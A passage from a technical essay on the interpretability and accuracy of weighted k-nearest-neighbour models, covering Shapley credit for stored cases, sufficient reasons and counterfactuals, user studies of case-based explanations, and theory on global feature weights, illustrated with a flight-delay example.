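sᵢ = (1/N) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

N is the number of cases, S runs over all sets of cases that exclude i, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. v(S) measures the model's performance with only the cases in S. The credits add up to the performance of the full store, interchangeable cases get equal credit, and a case that never changes the performance gets zero.

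For most models this calculation is hopeless, because N cases have 2ᴺ subsets. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact shortcut for k-NN. They wanted to divide payments among people who contribute data, such as patients who upload medical records. Their v(S) is the number of correct votes among the k nearest cases in S, divided by k. The shortcut sorts the cases by distance from the query and works inwards from the farthest:

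s_N = m_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/k] × [min(k, i)/i]

Here mᵢ is 1 if the i-th nearest case has the query's true class and 0 otherwise. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as N log N. Because the feature weights affect only the order of the cases, the method works unchanged for weighted Euclidean distance.

Suppose the query flight did leave late (by more than 15 minutes). With equal weights and k = 2, the credits are as follows.

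| Case | Rank by distance | Left late? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | 1/3 |
| C | 2 | no | −1/6 |
| B | 3 | yes | 1/3 |
| D | 4 | no | 0 |

The credits add up to 1/2 because one of the two retrieved flights voted correctly. B gets as much credit as A, even though the model didn't retrieve B and removing it would change nothing. In a smaller store without A or C, B would be among the two nearest and would vote correctly. C gets negative credit because it takes B's place among the two nearest.

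These numbers measure how much each case helps the model reach a known answer. They can't explain tonight's forecast before the flight has left, so they are more useful for auditing the stored cases. A strongly negative average credit over many past queries suggests that a case is mislabelled or otherwise misleading. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million cases, and the exact one was up to a thousand times as fast as a standard approximation by random sampling. They also give a version for numeric outcomes, based on squared error. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, changed the performance measure v(S) and detected mislabelled cases better on most datasets.

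The shortcut fails when closer cases get larger votes. Jia and colleagues' exact method for that setting needs time proportional to Nᵏ, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 1,000 cases and k = 5. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) reduces the growth to N² by changing the problem slightly. Its method scores only whether the predicted class is right and rounds the vote weights to a limited set of values. The rounding can create ties between cases but never reverses their order. In the paper's experiments, these credits were better than the equal-vote version at finding mislabelled and noisy cases.

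### Where a trace falls short

People who call weighted k-NN interpretable may mean that its trace is faithful to the model, that it is short enough to follow, or that it shows what would have changed the outcome. The first is true whenever the search is exact, but the other two depend on the data.

A mislabelled neighbour doesn't make the trace any less faithful. If someone had typed B's delay as 3 minutes instead of 35, the forecast would be (3 + 40)/2 = 21.5 minutes, and the trace would reproduce it exactly. An analyst might notice that 3 and 40 are far apart and look up both records. The removal test would help less, because it measures how much a case affects the forecast, not whether its record is correct. Without B the forecast is 24 minutes, a change of only 2.5, compared with 13.5 when B's record is correct, so the false record looks less influential here than the true one.

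Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose two systems both logged flight B, so the store holds it twice. With weights of 4 and 0.25, the two nearest cases are now the two copies, and the forecast is 35 minutes. This forecast depends entirely on one real flight, and removing both copies changes it to 24. Removing only one copy brings in A and changes the forecast to 37.5, so testing one case at a time makes it look more stable than it is, even though the trace is faithful and very short.

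Shapley values only partly solve this. If the query flight left late, A and B get credit of 1/2 each when B appears once. When B appears twice, A and the two copies get 1/3 each, so the duplicated flight gets two thirds of the credit. Jia and colleagues also describe a version that adds or removes all of one contributor's records together, which would treat the copies as a unit. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to Mᵏ for M contributors, and someone has to know which records belong together.

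With hundreds of features, the trace becomes long. If each case is described by 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a small image, its distance has 784 terms, and the distances for five neighbours have 3,920 in total. Guidotti and colleagues measure the complexity of a single prediction by counting only the retrieved cases, so their measure is 5 whether each case has two features or 784. They acknowledge elsewhere that distances become harder to interpret as the number of features grows.

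### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) accept that the neighbours determine the prediction. But they consider it impractical to explain a prediction by naming the neighbours when each has hundreds or thousands of features whose relative importance is unclear. They propose instead to explain which of the query's own feature values led to its class.

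One such explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of the query's features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *minimum* sufficient reason has as few features as possible. A *minimal* one may have more, but dropping any of them would lose the guarantee. In an example from the paper, a case is positive when its third feature is "yes" and at least one of the other two is also "yes". For a query with three "no" values, the third feature is enough to guarantee a negative result, and so are the first two together. Both sets are minimal, but only the one-feature set is minimum.

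The other explanation is a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the query that gets a different class. The most useful one is usually the closest to the query. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4 that a model with k = 1 classifies correctly. Flipping 13 of its 784 black-or-white pixels is enough to change the prediction to 9. A list of 13 pixels is much easier to examine than two complete images.

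The flight example has both kinds of explanation. With k = 1 and weights of 4 and 0.25, the nearest flight is B and the predicted class is "late". The previous-leg delay of 42 minutes is a sufficient reason by itself, because A or B remains the nearest flight at any level of congestion. The closest counterfactual reduces the previous-leg delay to about 30 minutes and congestion from 0.30 to 0.27, which makes D the nearest flight. This counterfactual describes only the model and is not evidence that tonight's flight would leave on time if the aircraft arrived 12 minutes earlier.

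The definition of a sufficient reason can be stricter than a user needs because it also covers impossible feature values. With k = 3, the previous-leg delay no longer guarantees "late", but only because impossible values, such as a congestion of 52 on a scale that ends at 1, would change the vote. A designer could avoid this by limiting each feature to its real range.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these explanations are to compute for two-class problems with an odd k. In the table, "easy" means that for a fixed k, computing time grows polynomially with the size of the data, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this.

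| Distance | Closest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Checking a sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, numeric features | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Manhattan, numeric features | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Number of mismatches, yes-or-no features | hard | easy | hard | hard |

Finding a minimal sufficient reason is easy whenever it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient. A program can start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the remaining ones are still sufficient.

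Euclidean distance does best because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface, so the region where the model predicts each class has flat boundaries. Standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in such a region or check whether it contains a point with certain values fixed. With Manhattan distance, the boundary between two cases bends, and finding the closest counterfactual is hard even with only one stored case of each class.

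The favourable results also apply to weighted Euclidean distance, since rescaling the axes turns it into ordinary Euclidean distance. They don't automatically extend to tables with categorical features, because a counterfactual can only switch a yes-or-no value between 0 and 1, not change it partway. The choice of distance doesn't cause this difficulty, since squared Euclidean distance on yes-or-no values equals the number of mismatches, so Euclidean distance and mismatch counts retrieve the same neighbours.

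Problems classed as "easy" can still take a long time to solve. For Euclidean distance, the running time of the paper's methods grows as the number of cases raised to a power proportional to k, and Barceló and colleagues prove that no algorithm is likely to avoid this kind of growth for counterfactuals. "Hard" refers to the worst case, so ordinary problems may be manageable. Their tests used random yes-or-no data and images of handwritten digits on a 2020 laptop, always with k = 1. For counterfactuals on the yes-or-no data, a commercial solver for integer quadratic programs scaled much better than a logic solver, but it used eight processor threads while the logic solver used one. In the introduction, they mention thousands of cases and times under two minutes, but in the results section they more cautiously refer to hundreds of features and up to a thousand cases. Many practical case stores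 are much larger and use k above 1.

### How far global weights help

Part of Barceló and colleagues' objection is that nobody knows the relative importance of the features, and global weights provide some of that information. A feature with a weight of 0 cannot affect the prediction, so it never belongs in a minimal sufficient reason or a closest counterfactual. If a method sets 770 of 784 weights to 0, a person has to compare only 14 values per case. Small positive weights help less, because many small terms can add up to a large share of the distance.

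But the reasons for a prediction can vary between queries even though the weights stay the same. With k = 1 and weights of 4 and 0.25, the previous-leg delay is enough to explain why the query flight is classed as "late". For another flight with a previous-leg delay of 30 minutes, B and D are equally far away on that feature, so congestion decides between them. If congestion is above 0.85, the nearest flight is B and the prediction is "late", and if it is below 0.85, the nearest flight is D and the prediction is "not late". The minimum sufficient reason for this second flight therefore contains both features, even though the weight on congestion is still only 0.25.

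Global weights therefore deal with the objection well when only a few of them are above zero. When hundreds are above zero, a person still needs a separate calculation to find which features were enough for a particular prediction. The result would be as faithful as the trace, because the calculation would analyse the k-NN model itself rather than an imitation of it.

### Neighbours as evidence in hardware security

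*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) retrieves neighbours to help engineers inspect chips for hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip's design. The study describes each logic gate by five features, such as its distance from the chip's inputs and outputs, and predicts whether the gate belongs to a trojan. For every prediction, the system retrieves the five nearest training gates by Euclidean distance and lists each one's circuit, version, line number and net name (the label of the wire), so an engineer can find it in the original design.

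In the paper's reported results, an XGBoost tree ensemble makes the prediction and the system retrieves the five neighbours afterwards, so they are a post-hoc explanation. An engineer can trace each neighbour to its source but can't recompute the prediction from them. One passage in the paper instead describes the prediction as a majority vote among the neighbours.

Whitten and colleagues use a score called correspondence to measure how well the neighbours' classes match XGBoost's prediction. Each neighbour at distance d gets a vote of 1/(d + 1)², and the score is the share of the votes that goes to the class XGBoost predicted. If a gate has four trojan neighbours at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 and a harmless one at distance 2, a prediction of "trojan" scores about 93.5%. The average over the 11,392 test gates was 96.51%.

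This average can't show that the retrieved gates are relevant precedents, because trojans are rare. About 99.4% of the training gates are harmless, and XGBoost labelled 11,288 of the test gates harmless at the threshold the study chose. Five training gates picked at random would therefore agree with XGBoost's predictions about 98.5% of the time, which is higher than the reported figure.

The average correspondence for trojan gates, 75.28%, is more informative. XGBoost detected 50 of the 72 trojan gates in the test set and missed 22, so random neighbours would have agreed with it only about 31% of the time. The neighbours carry information about trojans, but they support the prediction much less consistently than one would expect from the 96.51% figure.

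Correspondence also measures whether the neighbours agree with the prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. If XGBoost misses a trojan and all five neighbours are harmless, the score is 100%. Of the 104 gates that XGBoost flagged, 54 were false alarms. Whitten and colleagues suggest that engineers review predictions with a score below 70%, but this rule would not catch a wrong prediction that the neighbours agree with.

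The study also applied two common post-hoc methods to the same XGBoost predictions. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values. The average correlation between their feature scores for a gate was only 0.30. This kind of disagreement cannot arise with a weighted k-NN distance, because each feature's contribution is a term in the distance itself.

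The precedents may be much weaker for unfamiliar designs. Whitten and colleagues split the gates at random, so the training and test sets both contained gates from the same 30 circuits. When they held out one circuit at a time, XGBoost's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for a family of closely related communication circuits and 0.06 for the other, more varied circuits. The score fell to 0.033 when they held out a whole family at a time. Whitten and colleagues attribute the low scores to the five features, whose values depend heavily on a circuit's overall size and connections. The nearest-neighbour system uses the same features to find neighbours, so a gate from a new kind of circuit could have five fully documented neighbours that resemble it mainly because their circuits are of similar size.

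## Whether similar cases help people judge a prediction

A trace can be faithful to the model without being useful to the reader. An engineer who sees five documented neighbours for a suspicious logic gate knows exactly where they came from, but may be no better at telling whether the prediction is right. Only experiments with people can determine whether seeing the neighbours helps.

The results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure. Many experimenters ask participants how convincing an explanation is, or how much they trust the system. Suppose a model classifies 100 flights as late or not late and gets 80 right. A dispatcher who accepts every prediction is also right 80 times. Explanations increase that number only if they lead the dispatcher to reject more wrong predictions than right ones. Explanations that make all 100 predictions more convincing would get high ratings without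 increasing the number of correct decisions.

### Cases compared with rules

In an early experiment, described in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) showed people predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal alcohol limit, based on details such as the length of the pub visit and the number of drinks. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Participants rated the cases significantly more convincing than the rules. There were 37 participants, according to Gates and Leake's survey of such experiments, *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. The result is good evidence that people find cases convincing in a subject they already know something about, but it doesn't show that cases helped anyone spot a wrong prediction.

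The same research group then studied a tool that advises hospital doctors on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection of small children (Doyle and Cunningham, 2006, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*). The tool supports each recommendation with a past patient, a short text comparing that patient with the current one, and a confidence estimate. Doyle and Cunningham concluded that this kind of explanation made the tool more useful to practitioners. Gates and Leake list 106 domain experts in one part of the evaluation and 14 in another, but the 106 may be a count of patients, because a later study of the same tool involved only a handful of doctors.

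That later study, *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008), reports ratings for 109 patients from the 12 clinicians who had treated them and from two specialists who reviewed the records. It measures agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the clinicians and the two specialists was 0.49 and 0.53 respectively on whether the tool's recommendation to admit or discharge was right, but 0.36 and −0.02 on whether the past patient was a useful explanation. On the second question, the two specialists agreed with each other no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.01.

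A designer therefore can't test such explanations on one or two experts and assume that other doctors will find the same cases useful. The clinicians also rated the tool higher than the specialists did. The study couldn't show whether the explanations improved decisions, because the team withheld the output until each clinician's next shift.

### Cases nearer the boundary

A more distant case is often a better argument for a prediction than the nearest one. If a friend wants to persuade you that you are over the drink-drive limit, it helps to name someone of your size who drank the same amount and failed the test, but it helps more to name someone who drank less and still failed. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, call such a case more marginal, meaning that it lies between the query and the *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes.

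The bronchiolitis tool chose its past patients in this way. In a sample output from Walsh and colleagues, the tool recommends admitting a patient aged 1.2 months. It cites an earlier patient who was slightly older and responded better to treatment, but whom the hospital still admitted. However, real cases rarely support the same conclusion on every feature. Before treatment, the earlier patient had moderate retractions (the chest drawing in with each breath) and the current patient had none, which weakens the argument for admission.

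*Explanation-oriented retrieval*, which Dónal Doyle and colleagues introduced in 2004, separates prediction from explanation. The system first predicts a class with k-NN. It then scores every stored case of that class with

utility = Σ wₐuₐ / Σ wₐ

where wₐ is the weight of feature a and uₐ is how strongly the case's value on that feature supports the prediction. For a drinker whom the system places over the limit, a case who drank slightly less gets a high u for the number of drinks, and one who drank much more gets a low u. The case with the highest utility becomes the explanation.

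A domain expert has to supply the u functions, one for each combination of feature and class, because a distance weight doesn't show whether a higher feature value makes the outcome more or less likely. Cummins and Bridge report that in the original test, an expert preferred the chosen case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

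Later results were mixed. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, reports that the 2006 evaluation covered bronchiolitis, blood alcohol and an online clinic, and that participants favoured the marginal cases only for bronchiolitis. Doyle and colleagues suggested that the direction of each feature's effect is harder to see in a complicated subject, so a case that makes it obvious helps people more there.

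Cummins and Bridge proposed a method that needs no extra knowledge from an expert. Its simplest version finds the query's nearest miss, the closest case of a different class, and then shows the case of the predicted class closest to that miss. Suppose the flight store also held flight E, which left 25 minutes late after a previous-leg delay of 0.45 (27 minutes) and congestion of 0.20. With weights of 4 and 0.25, the nearest miss is D, and the late flight closest to D is E. The explanation would be that E left late even though its aircraft had arrived only 27 minutes late, compared with 42 for the query, and congestion was lighter.

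To test this method, Cummins and Bridge used records of 127 people from Dublin pubs. Thirty staff and students each saw six pairs of explanation cases and chose the more convincing of each pair. They preferred the simple method to Doyle's hand-made utility functions by 27 to 2, with one undecided. The result is narrow, because every prediction in the test was correct and 16 of the 30 participants had already heard the idea behind marginal cases. No pair included the plain nearest neighbour, so the test compared only ways of picking marginal cases and can't show that marginal cases are better than near ones.

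Showing a marginal case also means that the explanation no longer shows how the model reached its forecast. E's squared distance from the query is 0.2525, so with k = 2 the model still averages A and B and forecasts 37.5 minutes. Removing E would not change the forecast, and nobody could recompute the forecast from E. Cummins and Bridge consider this a minor loss of fidelity. It may be minor for someone who only wants a reason to accept the prediction, but an auditor given E instead of A and B would check the wrong records.

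Cummins and Bridge point out that marginal cases are also more likely to contain errors, because a mislabelled case tends to lie at the edge of its supposed class. If someone had typed E's delay as 25 minutes instead of 5, the explanation would depend entirely on that error, while the forecast would still be 37.5.

The more serious problem is that the method selects the strongest support for whatever the model predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. A display could reduce this problem by showing A and B as the source of the forecast, E as an illustration, and D as the closest evidence against it.

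### Which distance gives useful evidence

Banks use models to flag possibly fraudulent transactions, and analysts then decide which alerts are real. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display that plots similar past transactions around each alert and colours them by whether they were fraudulent. A random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees) makes the prediction, so the neighbours are a post-hoc explanation.

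The study compared four distances. The first was the unweighted Euclidean distance between feature values. The second used global weights, set to the average size of each feature's SHAP value, which is its contribution to the forest's score. The third used local weights, set to the size of the SHAP values for the alert in question. The fourth was the distance between SHAP values instead of feature values, so two transactions counted as similar if their features had contributed similarly to the forest's scores.

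Weerts and colleagues made the comparison with simulated analysts, who estimated the chance that an alert was real from a vote of the k nearest neighbours, weighted by inverse distance. They checked whether these estimates ranked alerts better than the forest's own score, using the bank's data and three public datasets, with k from 1 to 500. Distance between SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, about customers who cancel a service, the plain and locally weighted distances were best for retrieving cases. Distance with global weights was not the best on any dataset.

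The simulated analyst is therefore just a k-NN model. The results show which neighbours carry information about the true class, but they do not show what a person would do with them. On the fraud data, it typically took at least 20 neighbours to beat the forest's own score, and few analysts have time to read 20 transactions for each alert. A shorter trace may be easy to follow but contain too little evidence.

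Only four real analysts took part, and they rated the display's usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether the display improved the analysts' decisions. In an earlier user study, they found no sign that SHAP explanations alone improved decisions.

### Similarity as people see it

A retrieved case can help only if the person can see why it is similar. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters while the model uses the shape.

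Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, measured how much this matters for images. A neural network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers or fewer, and the system measures Euclidean distance between the lists. If the network learns only to classify, images that look quite different to people can end up close together. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers which of two images looked more like a reference image, and trained the network to minimise

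λ × classification error + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

Here r is the reference image, a is the image the crowdworker chose as more similar to it, and b is the other image. The second term falls to zero once b's distance from r exceeds a's by at least 1. With λ at 0.5, both terms contribute.

The team then asked people to classify new images using one labelled example from each class, without showing them the network's prediction. Each condition had 30 participants, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

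| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Nearest in each class, ordinary network | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Nearest in each class, network trained on human judgements | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Nearest in the predicted class and farthest in the other, ordinary network | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Nearest in the predicted class and farthest in the other, network trained on human judgements | 97.8 | 90.0 |

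For butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's nearest examples helped people less than random ones did, though the network classified 97.5% of the images correctly by itself. An accurate model can therefore retrieve cases that mislead people. Training on human judgements fixed much of this problem, and the gains are large for experiments of this size. But every condition included examples, so the results don't show how people would have done without any. On the X-rays, lay people with the best pair of nearest examples still did much worse than the ordinary network, which was right 97.3% of the time.

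The last two rows show how easily the choice of examples can steer people. Picking the farthest example from the other class makes the predicted class look like the obvious answer. This raised people's accuracy because the network was usually right, but Liu and colleagues warn that in practice it would encourage people to rely on the network too much. They included this method to test the representations and do not recommend it.

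Better examples can't make up for looking at the wrong features. Liu and colleagues simulated a person classifying drawings of two invented insects, using a weighted Euclidean distance over four features, of which only head size and body size determined the species. With the new network's examples, the simulated person got every answer right when all four features had equal weight, but 76% right when all the weight was on tail length and texture.

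A weighted k-NN model on tabular data has an advantage here because it can list its weights next to the cases. A dispatcher can then at least see that the model weights previous-leg delay far more heavily than congestion. None of these experiments tested whether people use such a list.

### Do people understand models that reason from cases?

Supporters of case-based models often argue that people reason from past examples, so they will naturally understand a model that does the same. Poché and colleagues make a version of this argument, and *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) begins from a similar comparison with human memory. The argument supports using k-NN in real decisions only if people accept cases as reasons, they judge similarity roughly as the model does, and seeing the cases helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

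The blood-alcohol experiments support the first premise, but Dodge argues in *Position* that people seem to dislike case-based explanations, and Schoenborn and colleagues note that a person may reject a retrieved case because a decision based on other people's data feels impersonal. The experiments and these objections may be compatible, because someone rating a prediction about a stranger in a pub has little reason to mind the comparison, while someone whose own loan depends on it might.

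The second premise fails for the ordinary image networks in the butterfly experiment. It is more plausible when there are a few familiar features, but even then a person may weigh a feature differently in different situations, which a model with global weights cannot do. The number of features also matters, since Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to compare cases with only 14.

The evidence for the third premise is the weakest, and some of it suggests the opposite. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people in total, in which a case-based system retrieved similar examples to explain a neural network's predictions. When people saw these examples, they judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. Gates and colleagues report that in a 2021 study of 184 participants by Kenny and colleagues, explanations mainly affected how people understood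 misclassifications.

Participants may have found the mistakes understandable without accepting them. If a badly written 4 looks like several stored 9s, for example, seeing those 9s explains why the network called it a 9. But a dispatcher or doctor usually doesn't know the true answer, so a plausible neighbour with the wrong outcome could make a wrong prediction more believable to them. Participants' trust did fall once the error rate rose above about 4%.

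Weighted k-NN always carries this danger when k = 1, because the model copies its prediction from the single neighbour, so the two always agree. With a larger k, people can see when neighbours disagree. A display can also include the nearest case with the opposite outcome.

Gates and colleagues tested that kind of display. They analysed answers from 89 people, most with a scientific or technical background, who each rated 12 blood-alcohol predictions. The system showed either the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table or text about its similarities, or the nearest case from each side of the limit. Compared with the nearest case alone, adding a case from the other side of the limit lowered average ratings for convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Adding the table or text made no significant difference.

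Gates and colleagues describe the opposite case as detrimental, but lower trust may have been the right response, because about half of the predictions in their experiment were wrong and participants didn't know which. Ratings differed between correct and wrong predictions, apparently in the right direction. But participants were not asked to accept or reject predictions, so the study can't show which display would have led to better decisions.

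*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a similar result from a preliminary test with 12 people. The system added notes of caution when it was uncertain, which appeared to damage users' confidence. A designer who chose displays by such ratings would tend to remove the opposite cases and the cautions, which are the parts most likely to warn someone about a wrong prediction.

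## Why one set of weights can limit accuracy

A good display can help a dispatcher reject a wrong forecast, but it can't make the forecast more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues state that concentrating the learning in global weights can limit accuracy, without spelling out why. The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. Apart from storing cases, the model learns only one weight per feature and k.
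2. These weights give every neighbourhood the same shape, lined up with the feature axes.
3. In some tasks, different features matter in different regions, or features matter only in combination.
4. The store is finite, so the nearest cases lie some distance from the query, and the shape of the neighbourhood affects which outcomes the model uses.

If all of this holds, the model makes larger errors than one whose neighbourhoods can adapt to the task. A *neighbourhood* is the region around a query that just contains its k nearest cases. For the four flights, it is the ellipse elongated along the congestion axis. The ellipse shrinks where stored flights are dense and grows where they are sparse, but its proportions and orientation stay the same.

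### How little the weights can adjust

Ahmed and colleagues' flight-delay data have 42 features, so their k-NN model has 42 weights. Only the 41 independent ratios between these weights affect which cases it retrieves. The XGBoost ensemble in the same study has 500 trees with up to seven levels of splits, so it can hold up to 500 × 128 = 64,000 separate output values.

*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, gives an upper limit on how many different sets of predictions the weights can produce when k = 1. With m stored cases, l test cases and d features, there are at most (l × m(m − 1)/2)ᵈ. The number is limited because predictions change only when the weights cross a threshold, such as the ratio of 1.02 in the choice between flights B and C.

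With two features, only the ratio of the two weights matters, and the limit is much lower. Suppose there are 100 stored flights and 100 test flights. Each combination of a test flight and a pair of stored flights gives at most one threshold, so there are at most 100 × 4,950 = 495,000 thresholds. Apart from ties, the weights can therefore produce at most 495,001 sets of predictions. An unrestricted classifier could label the 100 test flights "late" or "not late" in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰.

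This lack of freedom makes the weights easy to learn. Devroye and colleagues show that the number of test cases needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of stored cases for the chosen weights to approach the best available. They consider it wasteful to set aside half the data to choose the weights.

The model also stores every case, so the number of weights understates what it can do. Adding a thousand flights can change its predictions near each of them without changing any weight.

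### With unlimited cases, the limit disappears

Even a perfect predictor makes mistakes if flights with identical features have different outcomes. If 10% of such flights leave late, the best prediction is "not late", and it is wrong 10% of the time. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the store grows, the error of k-NN with k = 1 approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the best possible error. For R = 10%, that is 18%. Their proof assumed certain conditions on the data, but Devroye proved the result without them in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981).

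Charles Stone proved a stronger result in 1977. As the store grows, the error of k-NN approaches R itself for any distribution of the data, provided that k grows without limit while its share of the store shrinks to zero. Setting k to the square root of the number of cases meets both conditions. It gives 10 neighbours for 100 cases (10% of the store) and 1,000 for a million (0.1%). The growing number of neighbours averages out chance differences between flights, and their shrinking share of the store keeps them close to the query.

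Stone's result holds for any fixed positive weights, because weighted k-NN is ordinary k-NN on rescaled features and the theorem covers rescaled features too. Rescaling is reversible, so it loses no information and leaves the best possible error unchanged. Devroye and colleagues prove a similar result for weights computed from the stored feature values, as long as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays bounded.

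A weight of 0 is an exception because adding more cases cannot make up for it. If congestion has a weight of 0, the model treats flights that differ only in congestion as identical. This does no harm if congestion is irrelevant once the other features are known. Otherwise, the model may never reach the lowest possible error.

These theorems give no guarantee for a store of a given size. Devroye and colleagues construct a task where adding a second case makes k-NN with k = 1 less accurate. In one version, the error rises from 18% with one stored case to about 19% with two. The claim that global weights limit accuracy therefore applies to finite stores, and how much it matters depends on how quickly the error falls as cases are added.

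### How many cases are enough

For numeric outcomes, such as minutes of delay, the rate comes from balancing two sources of error. Suppose there is a limit to how fast the outcome changes as the features change, and n cases are spread evenly across a space of d features.

Averaging k outcomes reduces the squared error from chance differences in proportion to 1/k. But a neighbourhood that holds k of the n cases has a width proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), and outcomes that far from the query differ from the query's own. This adds a squared error proportional to (k/n)^(2/d). Raising k reduces the error from chance and increases the error from distance. The two balance when k is proportional to n^(2/(2+d)), and the total squared error is then proportional to

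n^(−2/(2+d))

Halving the squared error with d features requires 2^((2+d)/2) times as many cases, which is 4 times as many for 2 features and 2,048 times as many for 20. The number grows because neighbourhoods become very wide when there are many features. With 2 features, a square that holds 1% of evenly spread cases covers 10% of each feature's range. With 20 features, the corresponding cube must cover 79% of each range, so the cases inside it are hardly near the query.

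*Gradients Weights improve Regression and Classification* (Kpotufe, Boularias and colleagues, 2016) cites Stone's 1982 proof that no method, k-NN or otherwise, can beat this rate on every task of this kind. A neural network or tree ensemble can do better than k-NN only on tasks with structure that it exploits and k-NN doesn't.

The figure for 20 features is also too pessimistic for many real stores. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, shows that the rate can depend on the number of ways the data actually vary, which may be much smaller than the number of features. If 20 features all follow from the aircraft's earlier delay and the weather, the cases lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

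Classification is also easier than estimating probabilities. A vote only has to pick the more common class, so an estimated 60% chance of lateness gives the same prediction as the true 90%. Devroye and colleagues prove that when a classifier predicts from such estimates, its error approaches the best possible error faster than the estimates approach the true chances.

### Where global weights help

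Global weights work well when the same few features matter everywhere. *Instance-Based Learning* gives the example of 20 features of which only 2 are relevant. If all of them vary evenly from 0 to 1, each adds an average of one sixth to the squared distance between two random cases. The 18 irrelevant features then make up 90% of the average squared distance, so the model chooses neighbours mostly by their similarity on irrelevant features. Setting the weights of those features to 0 leaves two features, and halving the squared error then takes 4 times as many cases instead of 2,048 times as many.

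Kpotufe and colleagues studied the more common situation in which every feature matters, but some matter more. Their method first makes rough forecasts with unweighted distances. To weight a feature, it shifts that feature's value slightly up and down in each stored case, measures how much the forecast changes, and averages the size of the change over all cases. The weight is this average slope or its square. The method then forecasts again using the weighted distance.

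The table shows some of their results for k-NN with every feature rescaled to the same variance. Each figure is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, so always predicting the average outcome would give about 1.

| Data | Features | Equal weights | Squared slopes as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett robot arm, joint 1 | 21 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Boston housing prices | 13 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
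| Concrete strength | 8 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Telecom bandwidth | 47 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

On the robot arm data, using one weight per feature cut the error by about half. On the telecom data, the weights made the error much larger, which Kpotufe and colleagues attribute to outliers and a setting they hadn't tuned. They add that later experiments with tuning reversed this result. In a gamma-ray classification task, the slopes were nearly the same for every feature, and the error rate hardly changed from 18.8%.

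Their theory explains why weighting features can improve accuracy and why the improvement is limited. Small weights on most features lengthen the neighbourhood in those directions, so it includes more cases and chance differences average out better. But if the outcome changes steeply along a feature, giving that feature a small weight groups cases with very different outcomes. Good weights must therefore be large for a few features and small for the rest, and the outcome must change little along the rest. One set of weights can't meet both conditions if each feature strongly affects the outcome somewhere.

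The gain from weighting should also shrink as the number of stored cases grows, because unweighted neighbourhoods eventually become small enough too. Kpotufe and colleagues varied the number of cases in three classification tasks. As cases were added, the gain shrank in two tasks and grew in the third.

### A task that no single set of weights fits

A thought experiment shows how large the loss can be. Suppose 200 cases lie at random in a square with two features, x and y, that each run from 0 to 1. Stripes 0.04 wide alternate between two classes. The stripes are vertical in the left half of the square, where x alone decides the class, and horizontal in the right half, where y alone decides it. The data contain no errors, and k is 1.

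With equal weights, the nearest case is about 0.035 away on average, almost the width of a stripe. It is therefore nearly as likely to have the wrong class as the right one, and accuracy is about 53%.

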